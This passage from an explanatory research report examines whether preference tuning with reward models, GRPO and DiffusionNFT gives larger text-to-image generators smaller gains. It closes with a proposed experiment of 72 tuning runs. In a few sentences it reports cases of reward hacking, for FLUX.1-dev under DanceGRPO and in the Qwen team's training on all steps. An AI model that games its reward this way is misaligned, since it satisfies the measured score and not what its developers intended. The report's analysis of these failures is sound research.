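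A better reward model may not remove the whole difference in gains. Evaluations by Gemini and GPT-5.4 differ on which generator gained more with the added rewards, and the human votes on Arena favour FLUX.2-dev. The reward model may still have limited Ideogram-4's gains, or Ideogram-4 may have had less for any reward model to correct.

Part of the problem may be that training a reward model on preferences makes it worse at recognizing what an image shows. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tested reward models by giving them one image and two descriptions, only one of them correct. On a test of object positions, PickScore and ImageReward chose the correct description about half the time, no better than guessing. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model it was built from scored 97.0%. Preference training improved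 HPSv3's accuracy at predicting human votes by 10 points but lowered its average score on the visual tests by 13.

Su and colleagues reduced this damage by adding training pairs that share an image and differ only in the description. They also tested a reward based on the probability of "yes", as in *RewardDance*. This reward preserved more of the model's visual ability than a separate scoring layer did, but was about 2 percentage points less accurate on human preferences. So a developer who only makes the reward model larger could lose some of the benefit during preference training.

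More human votes can also improve a reward model without making it larger. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev, with the added rewards, against versions of the same reward model trained on different numbers of votes. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million. The first tenfold increase in votes raised the log-odds of winning by 0.29, while the next 56-fold increase raised them by only 0.15, so extra votes had diminishing returns for this generator. Ban and colleagues didn't repeat the test with Ideogram-4, so their results don't show whether a stronger generator would keep benefiting from extra votes for longer.

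## What feedback adds to what a generator can already do

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes two effects of tuning. Sharpening makes a generator more reliable at something it already gets right some of the time, while unlocking brings success on prompts it almost always gets wrong. A larger generator probably gets more prompts right before tuning, so sharpening has less to add, but unlocking may still help a lot. Zhang and Liu measured both effects in a generator tuned with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models.

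### How GRPO tunes a flow model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, have the generator make a group of 24 images for each prompt, and score every image. They then compare each image with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct image earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and 6 of the 24 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct image has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. Training makes the steps that led to the correct images more probable and the other steps less probable. If all 24 images are correct, or none are, the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026, *A Survey of Flow Matching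 in Reinforcement Learning*).

A flow model's sampler has no randomness after the starting noise, so it has no probabilities for training to raise. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at every step. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes the result as:

noisy step = deterministic step − (s²/2t) × estimated noise + s × fresh noise

Here t is the share of noise in the unfinished image and s sets the amount of fresh noise. The middle term removes some of the old noise to offset the fresh noise. With t = 0.5 and s = 0.1, it reduces the old noise from 0.5 to 0.49, which lowers its variance from 0.25 to 0.2401. The fresh noise adds 0.01, bringing the total variance to 0.2501. With small enough steps, the noisy sampler therefore produces the same distribution of images as the deterministic one. But each step is now a draw from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the network and whose spread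 the developer fixes.

The training algorithm can then divide a step's current probability by its probability when the image was generated, and multiply this ratio by the advantage. Clipping limits the ratio, which removes the incentive to change a step's probability too much in one update. The KL penalty is also easy to calculate. The KL distance for each step is |m − m₀|²/(2s²), where m is the centre of the tuned generator's step and m₀ is the centre of the base model's.

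Flow-GRPO used GenEval's automatic checks as the reward and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The score was the same without the KL penalty, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used.

### One attempt or thirty-two

To find out how much of this gain the base model could already achieve, Zhang and Liu made 32 images with the base model and 32 with the tuned model for each of 553 GenEval prompts, using the same starting noise for both. Liu and colleagues had not used any of these prompts in training. Zhang and Liu counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object, which is stricter than GenEval's own rule. By this standard, tuning raised the share of correct images from 51% to 91%.

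Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of the n images for a prompt are correct, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 4 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 70%. The table gives averages over the prompts for each skill. Its last column shows how many attempts the base model needs to match a single image from the tuned generator.

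| Skill | pass@1, base | pass@1, tuned | pass@32, base | pass@32, tuned | Base attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 32 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |

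On the first four skills, the base model could already solve all but 6 of the 353 prompts within 32 attempts, and tuning made success much more likely on the first attempt. Zhang and Liu classify these gains as sharpening. Six unsolved prompts are too few to tell whether tuning could also have helped the model solve prompts it couldn't solve before.

By contrast, the base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The tuned generator got those 31 prompts right 93% of the time. Even with 128 attempts, the base model solved only 89% of the relation prompts, while the tuned generator got 94% right with one image.

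But with 128 attempts, the base model solved 20 of the 31 prompts it had never solved in 32. For the other 11, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Unlocking a prompt therefore partly means raising a low success rate.

Comparing prompts by difficulty gives better evidence that tuning did more on relations than make existing successes more frequent. After tuning, the success rate was 93% on relation prompts that the base model had never solved and 95% on those it had solved 9 to 16 times in 32. On the other five skills, the same two groups ended at 31% and 93%. If tuning had only made existing successes more frequent, the relation prompts with no successes should have lagged behind too.

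All these figures depend on one object detector, which also supplied the reward during training. For "a purple bear", both models drew a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong every time. People might have accepted it, but Zhang and Liu didn't ask anyone to judge the images.

### Why one run did both

Zhang and Liu's explanation starts with what the generator can learn from a group of 24 images made for one prompt. If the base model succeeds on the prompt with probability p, all 24 images fail with probability (1 − p)^24, which is 62% when p = 2%. The reward gives partial credit for drawing both objects, so the generator can still learn to include them from a group in which every image fails. But the reward gives no partial credit for almost getting the arrangement right, so the generator can't learn where to put the objects from a group with no correct arrangement.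 The developer has also fixed the amount of noise, so training can't increase it to make the images more varied. Training on that prompt alone can therefore only make existing successes more common.

Feedback on one prompt can affect others because all prompts share the same network. When the base model drew both requested objects, it arranged them correctly only 39% of the time, which suggests that it often failed to use the relation word. If so, training on a success from one relation prompt makes the network more likely to use that word, which helps on prompts that have had no success. Zhang and Liu argue that unlocking such prompts requires a fault common to many prompts, some successes to learn from, and enough prompts with that fault in training. Relations made up 41% of the training prompts. The purple bear failure doesn't meet the first condition because it comes from how the model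 processes one particular phrase.

They tested this with training runs of their own, in which 20 of GenEval's 80 object types never appeared. One run used only relation prompts. They then compared prompts whose two objects had both appeared in training with prompts whose two objects were both new. "Unsolved" refers to prompts the base model had failed 32 times:

| Images generated in training | pass@1, trained objects | pass@1, new objects | Unsolved prompts, trained objects | Unsolved prompts, new objects |
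|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

At first, the generator improved equally on both kinds of prompt and hardly ever solved the unsolved ones. Later it began to solve them, mostly when they contained objects it had been trained to place. Training on the exact prompt made no difference. After 78,000 images, pass@1 was 0.53 both for training prompts and for new prompts with familiar objects.

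These results fit the explanation but are only a weak test of it. Zhang and Liu had said in advance that unlocking might reach new objects at once or spread from practised ones, so either result would have fit their account. The early gains were also so small that, whatever caused them, they would have looked like sharpening. Each run used a single random seed, and the unsolved groups contained only 13 and 17 prompts.

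Liu and colleagues' test suggests that the gap between objects used in training and new ones narrows with more training. They also trained on 60 object types and tested on the other 20, but with larger groups and more computing power. The score for relations between new objects rose from 0.26 to 0.84. Zhang and Liu's base model could solve only 76% of relation prompts in 32 attempts, as judged by GenEval's rule. If the two sets of prompts were about equally hard, a score of 0.84 means tuning must have enabled the model to solve some prompts with new objects that the base model could not solve in 32 attempts.

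### Choosing an image instead of tuning the generator

Where tuning only sharpens what a generator can already do, a developer can get much of the same benefit by making several images and keeping the best. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of the tuned generator's gain could be recovered by sampling eight images from the base model and using the same detector to choose the best. This recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than relations, but only 41% on relations. Even with 32 images, it recovered only 63% on relations.

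Best-of-N can beat tuning when a learned reward model scores the images. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, tried both on Janus-Pro, which scored 78.0 on GenEval before tuning. Keeping the best of four images raised the score to between 82.1 and 84.5, depending on the reward model. Tuning with the same three reward models gave 79.2 to 81.0 with GRPO and 77.3 to 80.0 with DPO. But they tuned on longer prompts from another benchmark, so this comparison measures how well the training transferred to a different kind of prompt. Best-of-4 also requires generating four images for each one a user receives, whereas a tuned generator needs only one.

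Better generators need fewer attempts to get a prompt right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reaching 99% takes seven images at p = 0.5 but only two at p = 0.9. On prompts that a large generator usually gets right, generating a second image and having a reliable judge pick the better one can therefore provide most of the benefit of tuning.

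### How much room a larger generator has

When an image is either right or wrong, a generator with success rate p can gain at most 1 − p from tuning, no matter how good the feedback and training method are or how many labels are used. For example, a small generator that succeeds on half of its attempts could gain up to 50 percentage points, while a larger one that succeeds on 90% could gain at most 10.

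The same limit carries over to votes if people care only about correctness. Suppose they prefer a correct image to an incorrect one and otherwise choose at random. If tuning raises the success rate from p to q, the tuned generator wins outright with probability q(1 − p), loses outright with probability p(1 − q), and wins half of the remaining comparisons. Its win rate is then:

w = 1/2 + (q − p)/2

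With perfect tuning, the small generator wins 75% of comparisons with its base model, for a preference gain of 1.10. The larger one wins only 55%, for a gain of 0.20. It gains less because its base model already produces a correct image in most comparisons, so both images are correct and the voter has no reason to prefer either.

The log-odds of success has no such limit. Removing nine tenths of the errors takes the small generator from 50% to 95% and the large one from 90% to 99%. These are gains of 45 and 9 percentage points, but 2.94 and 2.40 in log-odds. So a comparison in percentage points, or in votes on correctness, can show steeply diminishing returns even when tuning removes the same share of errors at both sizes.

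Published scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the bigger model in the same family, show where this would matter. Liu and colleagues tuned only the Medium version, so the last column below gives an upper limit, not a result:

| GenEval skill | Medium, untuned | Medium, tuned | Medium's gain | Large, untuned | Most that Large could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
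| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Spatial relations | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Even a perfect score would give the larger model a smaller overall gain than the Medium version had, so a smaller overall gain is not evidence of how well large models learn. The larger model could still gain as much or more on colours and on pairs of coloured objects.

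Harder prompts give the larger generator room to improve again. If it succeeds on only half of its attempts, it can gain up to 50 points. It may gain more than the smaller one, because a generator can learn an all-or-nothing skill from a group of images only if at least one of them is a success. Suppose a small generator gets a difficult prompt right once in a thousand attempts and a large one gets it right once in twenty. A group of 24 images then contains at least one success 2% of the time for the small generator and 71% of the time for the large one, so the large one could learn the skill while the small one learns almost nothing.

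At the other extreme, a generator can succeed too often to learn much from a prompt. If it gets the prompt right 99% of the time, 79% of its groups contain no failures and so provide no signal about correctness. A training set that suits a small generator may therefore waste much of a large one's training.

Limited room for improvement can explain why a generator gains little from feedback, but not why it gets worse. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned two generators with DanceGRPO, using a reward that combined a human-preference score with a measure of fit to the prompt. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.9 billion parameters) rose from 0.42 to 0.51, while FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

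Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, and partly blame dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 get exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the smaller differences may be only noise in the reward model. This could hurt a large generator more if its images for a prompt are closer in quality. When Sun and colleagues stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation and gave more weight to large differences, FLUX rose slightly, to 0.67, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached 0.53. The larger generator still gained less, but the training method had caused most of the apparent effect of size. The two generators also come from different families, and the two parts of the reward were weighted differently for each.

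### Why taste has no fixed ceiling

If a prompt asks for four dogs, an image that shows four dogs can't become more correct, but it can always be better lit or more interesting. A base model that gets prompts right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points in correctness. High image quality doesn't limit preference gain in the same way, because the tuned generator could win nearly every comparison with the base model as long as better images are possible.

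A large gain in correctness can also come with almost no gain in predicted preference. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's checks, its PickScore on a general set of prompts barely changed, from 22.34 to 22.37. When they used PickScore as the reward, it rose to 23.53, but that run was trained directly on the score being measured. Zhang and Liu's results on sharpening and unlocking may therefore be weak evidence about how generators learn what people find attractive.

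With best-of-N sampling, the preference gain can be the same whatever the generator's quality. Suppose a judge picks the best of N images, and a voter who always agrees with the judge compares it with one more image from the same generator. All N + 1 images are equally likely to be the best, so the picked image wins with probability N/(N + 1). Its odds of winning are N to 1, so the preference gain is ln N. For the best of eight images, the gain is 2.08, whether the generator is poor or excellent.

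Real voters are inconsistent, so the preference gain from picking the best of eight images is smaller when a generator's images are close in quality. If the standard deviation of quality for a prompt is 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale for a small generator and 0.3 for a large one, the gain is roughly 1.1 for the small generator and 0.4 for the large one.

Tuning can make a generator's images more alike. Zhang and Liu found that the average difference between images for the same prompt fell by a third after Flow-GRPO, and most of the fall remained when they compared only correct images. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a KL penalty, different starting noise produced nearly identical images. A voter who sees one image from each generator can't notice this, so the win rate may rise while users who ask for several versions of an image get less variety.

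## What developers of the largest image generators report

The strongest image generators of late 2026 are closed products, and little is public about their size or training. People have voted on versions of three lower-ranked generators, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from before and after preference tuning. All three improved, though one gained much less than the other two. So preference tuning still helps some large generators, but these results can't show whether it helps them less than it helps smaller ones.

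### The largest are not the strongest

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks generators by human votes. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI held the first three places, led by GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst with a rating of 1195. SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (1153), Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 (1148) and Google's Nano Banana 2 (1124) followed. The highest-ranked generator that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, was 18th with 1035. The 160-point gap implies that voters would choose GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst's image over Qwen-Image-2.1's about 72% of the time.

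Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft held the top seven places in the art category on Arena (2026). Qwen-Image-2.1 was still the best open model.

Among generators of known size, those with more parameters don't reliably rate higher on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Qwen-Image-2.0 rates 961 and its predecessor 888, though the newer model has 7 billion parameters and the older one 20 billion, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*. Ideogram-4, with 9.3 billion parameters, rates 1011 at its quality setting, slightly above FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion and rates 1000. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 has about 80 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active at a time. It rates 944, or 994 in its Instruct version. Gains from preference labels could therefore shrink as generators get better but not as they get bigger, or the reverse.

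### Three generators before and after tuning

Alibaba's Qwen team tuned the first generator in this table, and Ban and colleagues tuned the other two. The ratings come from human votes.

| Generator | Parameters | Labels | Tuning method | Rating before | Rating after | Preference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 7 billion | Human scores from 1 to 5; number not reported | GRPO, then distillation | 1115 | 1193 | 0.45 |
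| FLUX.2-dev | 32 billion | About 5 million human votes, plus AI labels | DiffusionNFT | 1133 | 1202 | 0.40 |
| Ideogram-4 | 9.3 billion | The same votes, plus AI labels | DiffusionNFT | 1204 | 1224 | 0.11 |

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team tuned its image generator. Human annotators scored each image from 1 to 5, and the team trained vision-language models to predict the scores, with separate reward models for fit to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. The reward is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, if the model assigns 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the reward is 4.4.

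These scores aren't preference labels in the usual sense, because the annotator judges one image at a time. Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on choices between two images, which led to worse pictures. They suggest that scores are more informative because they show how good an image is, while choices show only which image is better. However, they support the comparison with sample images and report no votes. The two groups of annotators also had different instructions. Those choosing between images had to consider fit to the prompt and distortions before texture and beauty, whereas those giving scores rated quality and fidelity separately, so the instructions may have mattered more than the type of label. If scores are better, Qwen-Image-2.0 might have gained less than 0.45 from ordinary preference labels.

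The generator improved in all eight prompt categories that the team tracked, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91). Qwen-Image-Bench scores images using a model trained on more than 130,000 examples labelled by professional artists. The generator had room to improve on this benchmark, since it scored 55.2 before tuning and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 64.7. Tuning raised its score to 57.8, which closed just over a quarter of the gap.

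Part of the gain may come from the choice of training prompts. Xu and colleagues used the base model to generate several images for each prompt, and kept only the prompts whose images differed in reward by more than a set amount. A fair comparison of two model sizes would need to repeat this filtering for each model.

Xu and colleagues tuned one copy of the generator to make images and another to edit them, then trained a third copy, starting from the base model, to imitate both. This last stage further complicates the comparison, because the 78-point rise measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and imitation. The earlier *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows the effect of preference tuning only through sample images.

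Ban and colleagues' method, DiffusionNFT, doesn't need the step-by-step probabilities that GRPO uses. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, and each image gets a weight r between 0 and 1 that depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. The method then adds noise to the image and has the generator predict the velocity between noise and image. If v is the correct velocity, v_old is the prediction of the generator that made the image and v_new is the prediction of the generator in training, the loss is:

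loss = r × |v₊ − v|² + (1 − r) × |v₋ − v|²

where v₊ = v_old + β(v_new − v_old) and v₋ = v_old − β(v_new − v_old).

The first term favours changes that bring the prediction closer to the correct velocity, and the second favours the opposite changes. When v_new still equals v_old, the net push towards the image is proportional to 2r − 1. At first, therefore, an average image (r = 0.5) has no effect, while training moves the generator towards a better image and away from a worse one.

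Some of FLUX.2-dev's larger gain came from an extra step. Ban and colleagues tuned it once with penalties for known faults and once without, then averaged the two sets of changes to its weights. They tuned Ideogram-4 only without penalties. After the run without penalties alone, FLUX.2-dev's rating was 1190, a gain of 0.33, still three times Ideogram-4's. Its rating rose 38 points more than Ideogram-4's. If this rating is about as precise as the final one, the uncertainty is about 24 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

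The generator with fewer parameters therefore gained less, but the two generators come from different companies, which may have already tuned them on different preferences before release.

### Two sizes with the same labels

None of these three results compares two sizes of the same generator. Ban and colleagues list their small number of base models as a limitation because it makes the effect of scale hard to assess. The two older comparisons within a model family don't settle the question either. Stability AI tuned Stable Diffusion 3 at 2 and 8 billion parameters but trained the smaller model for twice as many steps. ByteDance's *RewardDance* experiment with Seedream-3.0 and its Lite version measured only the benefit of a larger reward model.

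Ratings of FLUX.2 klein, from Black Forest Labs, are weak evidence about preference labels because the leaderboard doesn't specify how the rated versions differ. Artificial Analysis lists the model at 4 and 9 billion parameters, with a version called Base and one other version at each size. The other version leads Base by 68 points at 4 billion parameters and by 39 points at 9 billion, or 0.39 and 0.22 in log-odds. The leads differ by 29 points, with an uncertainty of about 18, and a smaller lead at the larger size is what diminishing returns in size would produce. But if the versions differ in, for example, a method for making images in fewer steps, the ratings wouldn't measure the effect of preference labels.

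### What closed developers disclose

Announcements of closed generators focus on features and rankings. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026 in two versions, Flare for speed and Sunburst for detail. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes faster generation, new editing tools and a setting that controls how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. These details don't show the model's size or the role of preference labels in its training. Google didn't disclose the parameter count, architecture or training methods of Nano Banana Pro.

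Ratings of successive versions cannot replace these details. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5, almost exactly what Qwen-Image-2.0 gained from tuning. But a new version can also have better training data or a different design. Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 73 points higher than Qwen-Image on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, but it also had a new image encoder, new data and about a third as many parameters.

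Alibaba may be publishing less as well. It released Qwen-Image-3.0 in July 2026 through an invitation-only service, and The Decoder considers a release of the weights unlikely (*Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text*). Without the weights, outside researchers can't repeat the tuning or compare the generator with its base model.

### Why developers keep paying

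Companies still use preference tuning on generators that already make good images, so it probably still brings them some benefit. If tuning made no difference, a company like Alibaba would probably notice when comparing its generator before and after, and would have little reason to keep paying for it.

But the decision to tune shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose the preference gain falls from 0.8 for one generator to 0.4 for its successor, while the number of users triples. If the benefit is proportional to both, tuning is worth 1.5 times as much for the successor. The developer would have more reason to pay for it, and an outsider who saw only the decision couldn't tell that the gain had shrunk.

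For the largest services, even a tiny gain may be worth having. Mediasat reports that users of OpenAI's image models make 4 billion images a week. If a tuned generator won only 51% of comparisons with its base model, a preference gain of 0.04, about 2.04 billion images a week would be better than the base model's and 1.96 billion would be worse, a net improvement for 80 million images.

Small gains can also matter for publicity. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 20 extra points would lift FLUX.2-dev from 41st place to about 28th, because many generators have similar ratings. Microsoft put its second place on Arena in the headline of its announcement. A company competing for a high rank might pay for the last few points even if each costs more than the one before.

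Companies also have reasons for tuning that votes on text-to-image results don't capture. Qwen-Image-2.0's editing rating rose by 93 points, more than its text-to-image rating did, and one of its editing rewards measures whether a person's face stays the same. Alibaba might therefore keep the tuning stage for editing even if it no longer improved text-to-image generation.

Developers also fix some failures by means other than tuning. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes an automated system that sorts the generator's failures by cause. The Qwen team uses reinforcement learning for some, adds pretraining data for those that reflect missing knowledge, and uses a separate model to rewrite prompts for those that come from poorly worded requests. The rewriting model started from a language model with 9 billion parameters, more than the image generator has. The team could keep using reinforcement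 learning even if it fixed a shrinking share of the failures.

Releasing a new version also doesn't prove that people prefer its images. In Arena's art category, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst rates four points below GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. The newer model was rated at its medium setting and might do better at a higher one. OpenAI could also have good reasons to release a generator that is faster and edits more precisely, even if its art is no more attractive.

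### The runs that go unpublished

Technical reports mostly describe the run that worked, and failures tend to appear as steps toward it. Xu and colleagues report that images eventually collapsed when they applied guidance both while generating images and while updating the model. Without guidance in either stage, the reward kept rising while the generator lost its ability to reproduce styles and the likenesses of famous people. Training on all 40 sampling steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. To solve these problems, the team used guidance only while generating images and trained on a subset of steps, mainly the noisiest. They don't report votes on any of the failed versions, so it is unclear how much worse those versions were than the base model.

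Ban and colleagues, who disclose more, applied the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT to FLUX.2-dev. The tuned model won 29.0% of comparisons with the untuned one when Gemini judged and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 did. The 29.0% win rate corresponds to a preference gain of −0.90, a loss twice as large as any gain in the table. Tuning with only a reward for including the requested content gave a win rate of about 37% with either judge. These runs were baselines for a new method, so Ban and colleagues had an unusual reason to publish them, but they may also have spent less effort on getting them to work.

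One of the baselines for Ideogram-4, an earlier recipe by some of the same researchers, won 40.1% of comparisons when Gemini judged them but 57.9% when GPT-5.4 did. The recipe failed by Gemini's judgments, but a team that used only GPT-5.4 could have reported a clear improvement.

Choosing the best of several versions introduces a milder bias. For every run, Ban and colleagues tested five checkpoints (saved versions of the generator) on 1,000 prompts and reported the best. If tuning had no effect and the five results were independent, the best would still win almost 52% of comparisons on average. The real bias is probably smaller because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. This bias doesn't affect the later votes on Arena. The 29% result is more striking because it was the best of five.

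In their survey of GRPO for generators, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers since mid-2025. Two of the survey's tables list results or benefits for twelve methods, and all twelve entries are favourable. These tables are meant to show what each method contributes, so they don't show how many attempts failed or whether failures are more common with large generators.

Selective publication could well hide diminishing returns. Suppose the true preference gain is 0.4 for small generators and 0.1 for large ones, each study measures it with a standard error of 0.1 (which takes about 400 independent comparisons), and researchers publish only when the measured gain is above 0.2. Almost every study of a small generator would be published, with an average gain of 0.41. Only about one in six studies of a large generator would be published, and their average gain would be 0.25 because the studies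 with lower measurements were left out. In the published studies, small generators would seem to gain 1.6 times as much as large ones, although the true ratio is four.

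## An experiment that would answer the question

To test whether larger generators gain less from preference labels, researchers would need to vary generator size, label source and number of labels in one experiment, and decide in advance how to interpret the result. Publishing this plan before the first run would make it much harder to leave an unwelcome result unreported.

### Four generators and 72 runs

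The smallest design worth running has four generators, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and the same architecture, image decoder and pretraining data. Each generator is tuned separately on human labels and on AI labels, with 2,500, 10,000 or 40,000 labels per run. Running every combination three times takes 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 tuning runs.

The experiment has to cover every combination of factors because the question is partly whether one factor changes the effect of another. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) tuned two models that fill in missing parts of images, varying the number of candidate images and the number of training samples one at a time. Both models showed similar trends, but this approach can't show whether more candidates make extra samples more useful.

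Chickering and colleagues describe how to train a suitable family of generators, although their largest has only 2 billion parameters. They found a good learning rate on their three smallest generators and reused it for the rest with μP, a method that adjusts a network's settings to its size. They left the smallest generator, with 60 million parameters, out of their fits because it didn't follow the trend of the others. Adding tiny generators is therefore a risky way to widen the range of sizes.

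The generators must all see the same images in pretraining so that they differ only in size. Under Chickering and colleagues' rule of 200 image tokens (cells of the compressed image) per parameter, the largest generator needs 1.6 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 billion images, counting repeats. That is eight times the optimum for the smallest generator. Chickering and colleagues found that extra data does little harm, but only for amounts up to twice the optimum. Giving each generator data in proportion to its size would mix the effects of size and data, since Shen and colleagues found that pretraining data affects later learning more than parameter count does.

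The experiment needs repeats because tuning can fail by chance. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* reports running two versions of its reinforcement learning method four times each, with different random seeds. Two runs of one version failed, while the other version gave similar results every time. Each repeat should have its own random seed and its own image pairs. Failed runs should stay in the analysis, because a higher failure rate among large generators would be part of the answer.

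### Own pairs and shared pairs

Each generator needs labels on its own images, since a vote between two old images may not help a newer generator improve. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) makes the related point that DPO on pairs collected beforehand is limited by what those pairs cover.

Training on pairs of images that the model generates during training may also change the apparent effect of size. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL each made eight images per prompt during training, and five scoring models picked the best and worst for DPO. On three sets of test prompts, the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 74.8%, 71.1% and 75.8% of comparisons with its base model, and the trained SDXL won 74.2%, 72.0% and 75.2% against its own. These results show no sign that the larger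 model gained less, but the same five scoring models also judged the final images, and the two generators differ in more than size.

Each base model would generate three separate sets of 40,000 image pairs, one for each repeat of the experiment. Runs with fewer labels would use subsets of these sets. Each pair would get one label from a person and one from an AI judge, so four base models would require 480,000 human labels.

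These pairs will become out of date as tuning proceeds, a problem *SAIL* describes. Collecting new pairs during the run would solve this but spoil the comparison of label sources. The copies trained on human and AI labels make different images once tuning starts, so people and the AI judge would no longer be labelling the same pairs. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used human feedback on the current generator's images directly as a reward, so a follow-up with new human votes during tuning is possible, perhaps for the smallest and largest generators only.

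Using only each generator's own pairs would leave another ambiguity. If a large generator's two images are usually close in quality, votes on them are noisier, and it may gain less for that reason alone. A further 24 runs should therefore tune all four generators on the same 40,000 pairs, again with both kinds of label and three repeats. A quarter of these pairs can come from each generator's labelled set, so the extra runs need no new training votes. The two sets of results could combine in four ways:

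| With own pairs | With shared pairs | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain shrinks with size | Gain shrinks with size | Larger generators have less to gain from labels |
| Gain shrinks with size | Gain stays the same | Larger generators' own pairs are less informative |
| Gain stays the same | Gain shrinks with size | Many shared images are worse than what larger generators make |
| Gain stays the same | Gain stays the same | Size has little effect in this range |

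The shared pairs favour the small generators, which can learn from images better than their own, while the largest generator has to learn mostly from images worse than its own. If the gain shrinks with size only when the generators train on shared pairs, that is therefore weak evidence that size itself is the cause. But a gain that holds steady on shared pairs would be strong evidence that large generators can still learn from labels, because these pairs put them at a disadvantage. A second person should also label a few thousand of each generator's own pairs, so that the researchers can compare rates of agreement and check how informative those pairs are.

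### What to keep the same

Equal numbers of training steps don't move different generators equally far from their base models. The researchers should save each generator several times during tuning, estimate its KL distance from its base model with the same noisy sampler, and compare the versions closest to a distance fixed in advance. Even within one run, the number of steps is a poor measure of this distance. At epoch 30 of one run in *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation*, the generator drew a pug without a body and was much further from its base model than at epochs 15 or 45.

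Comparing at a fixed KL distance could hide a real advantage if larger generators can move further before their images get worse. The plan should therefore include a secondary comparison of the best version from each run, chosen on prompts that aren't in the final test.

Training settings that suit one model size may work poorly for another. *Follow-Your-Preference* and its later version, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), searched for good values of the learning rate and of β, the strength of the KL penalty, before varying the number of labels. This experiment should try the same number of combinations for each pairing of model size and label source, say 12, for a total of 96 short trial runs. People should choose the best combination by voting on separate prompts, because an automatic judge might favour the settings that work best with AI labels. Fine-tuning all of each generator's weights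 would avoid the need to match the size of LoRA corrections across generators.

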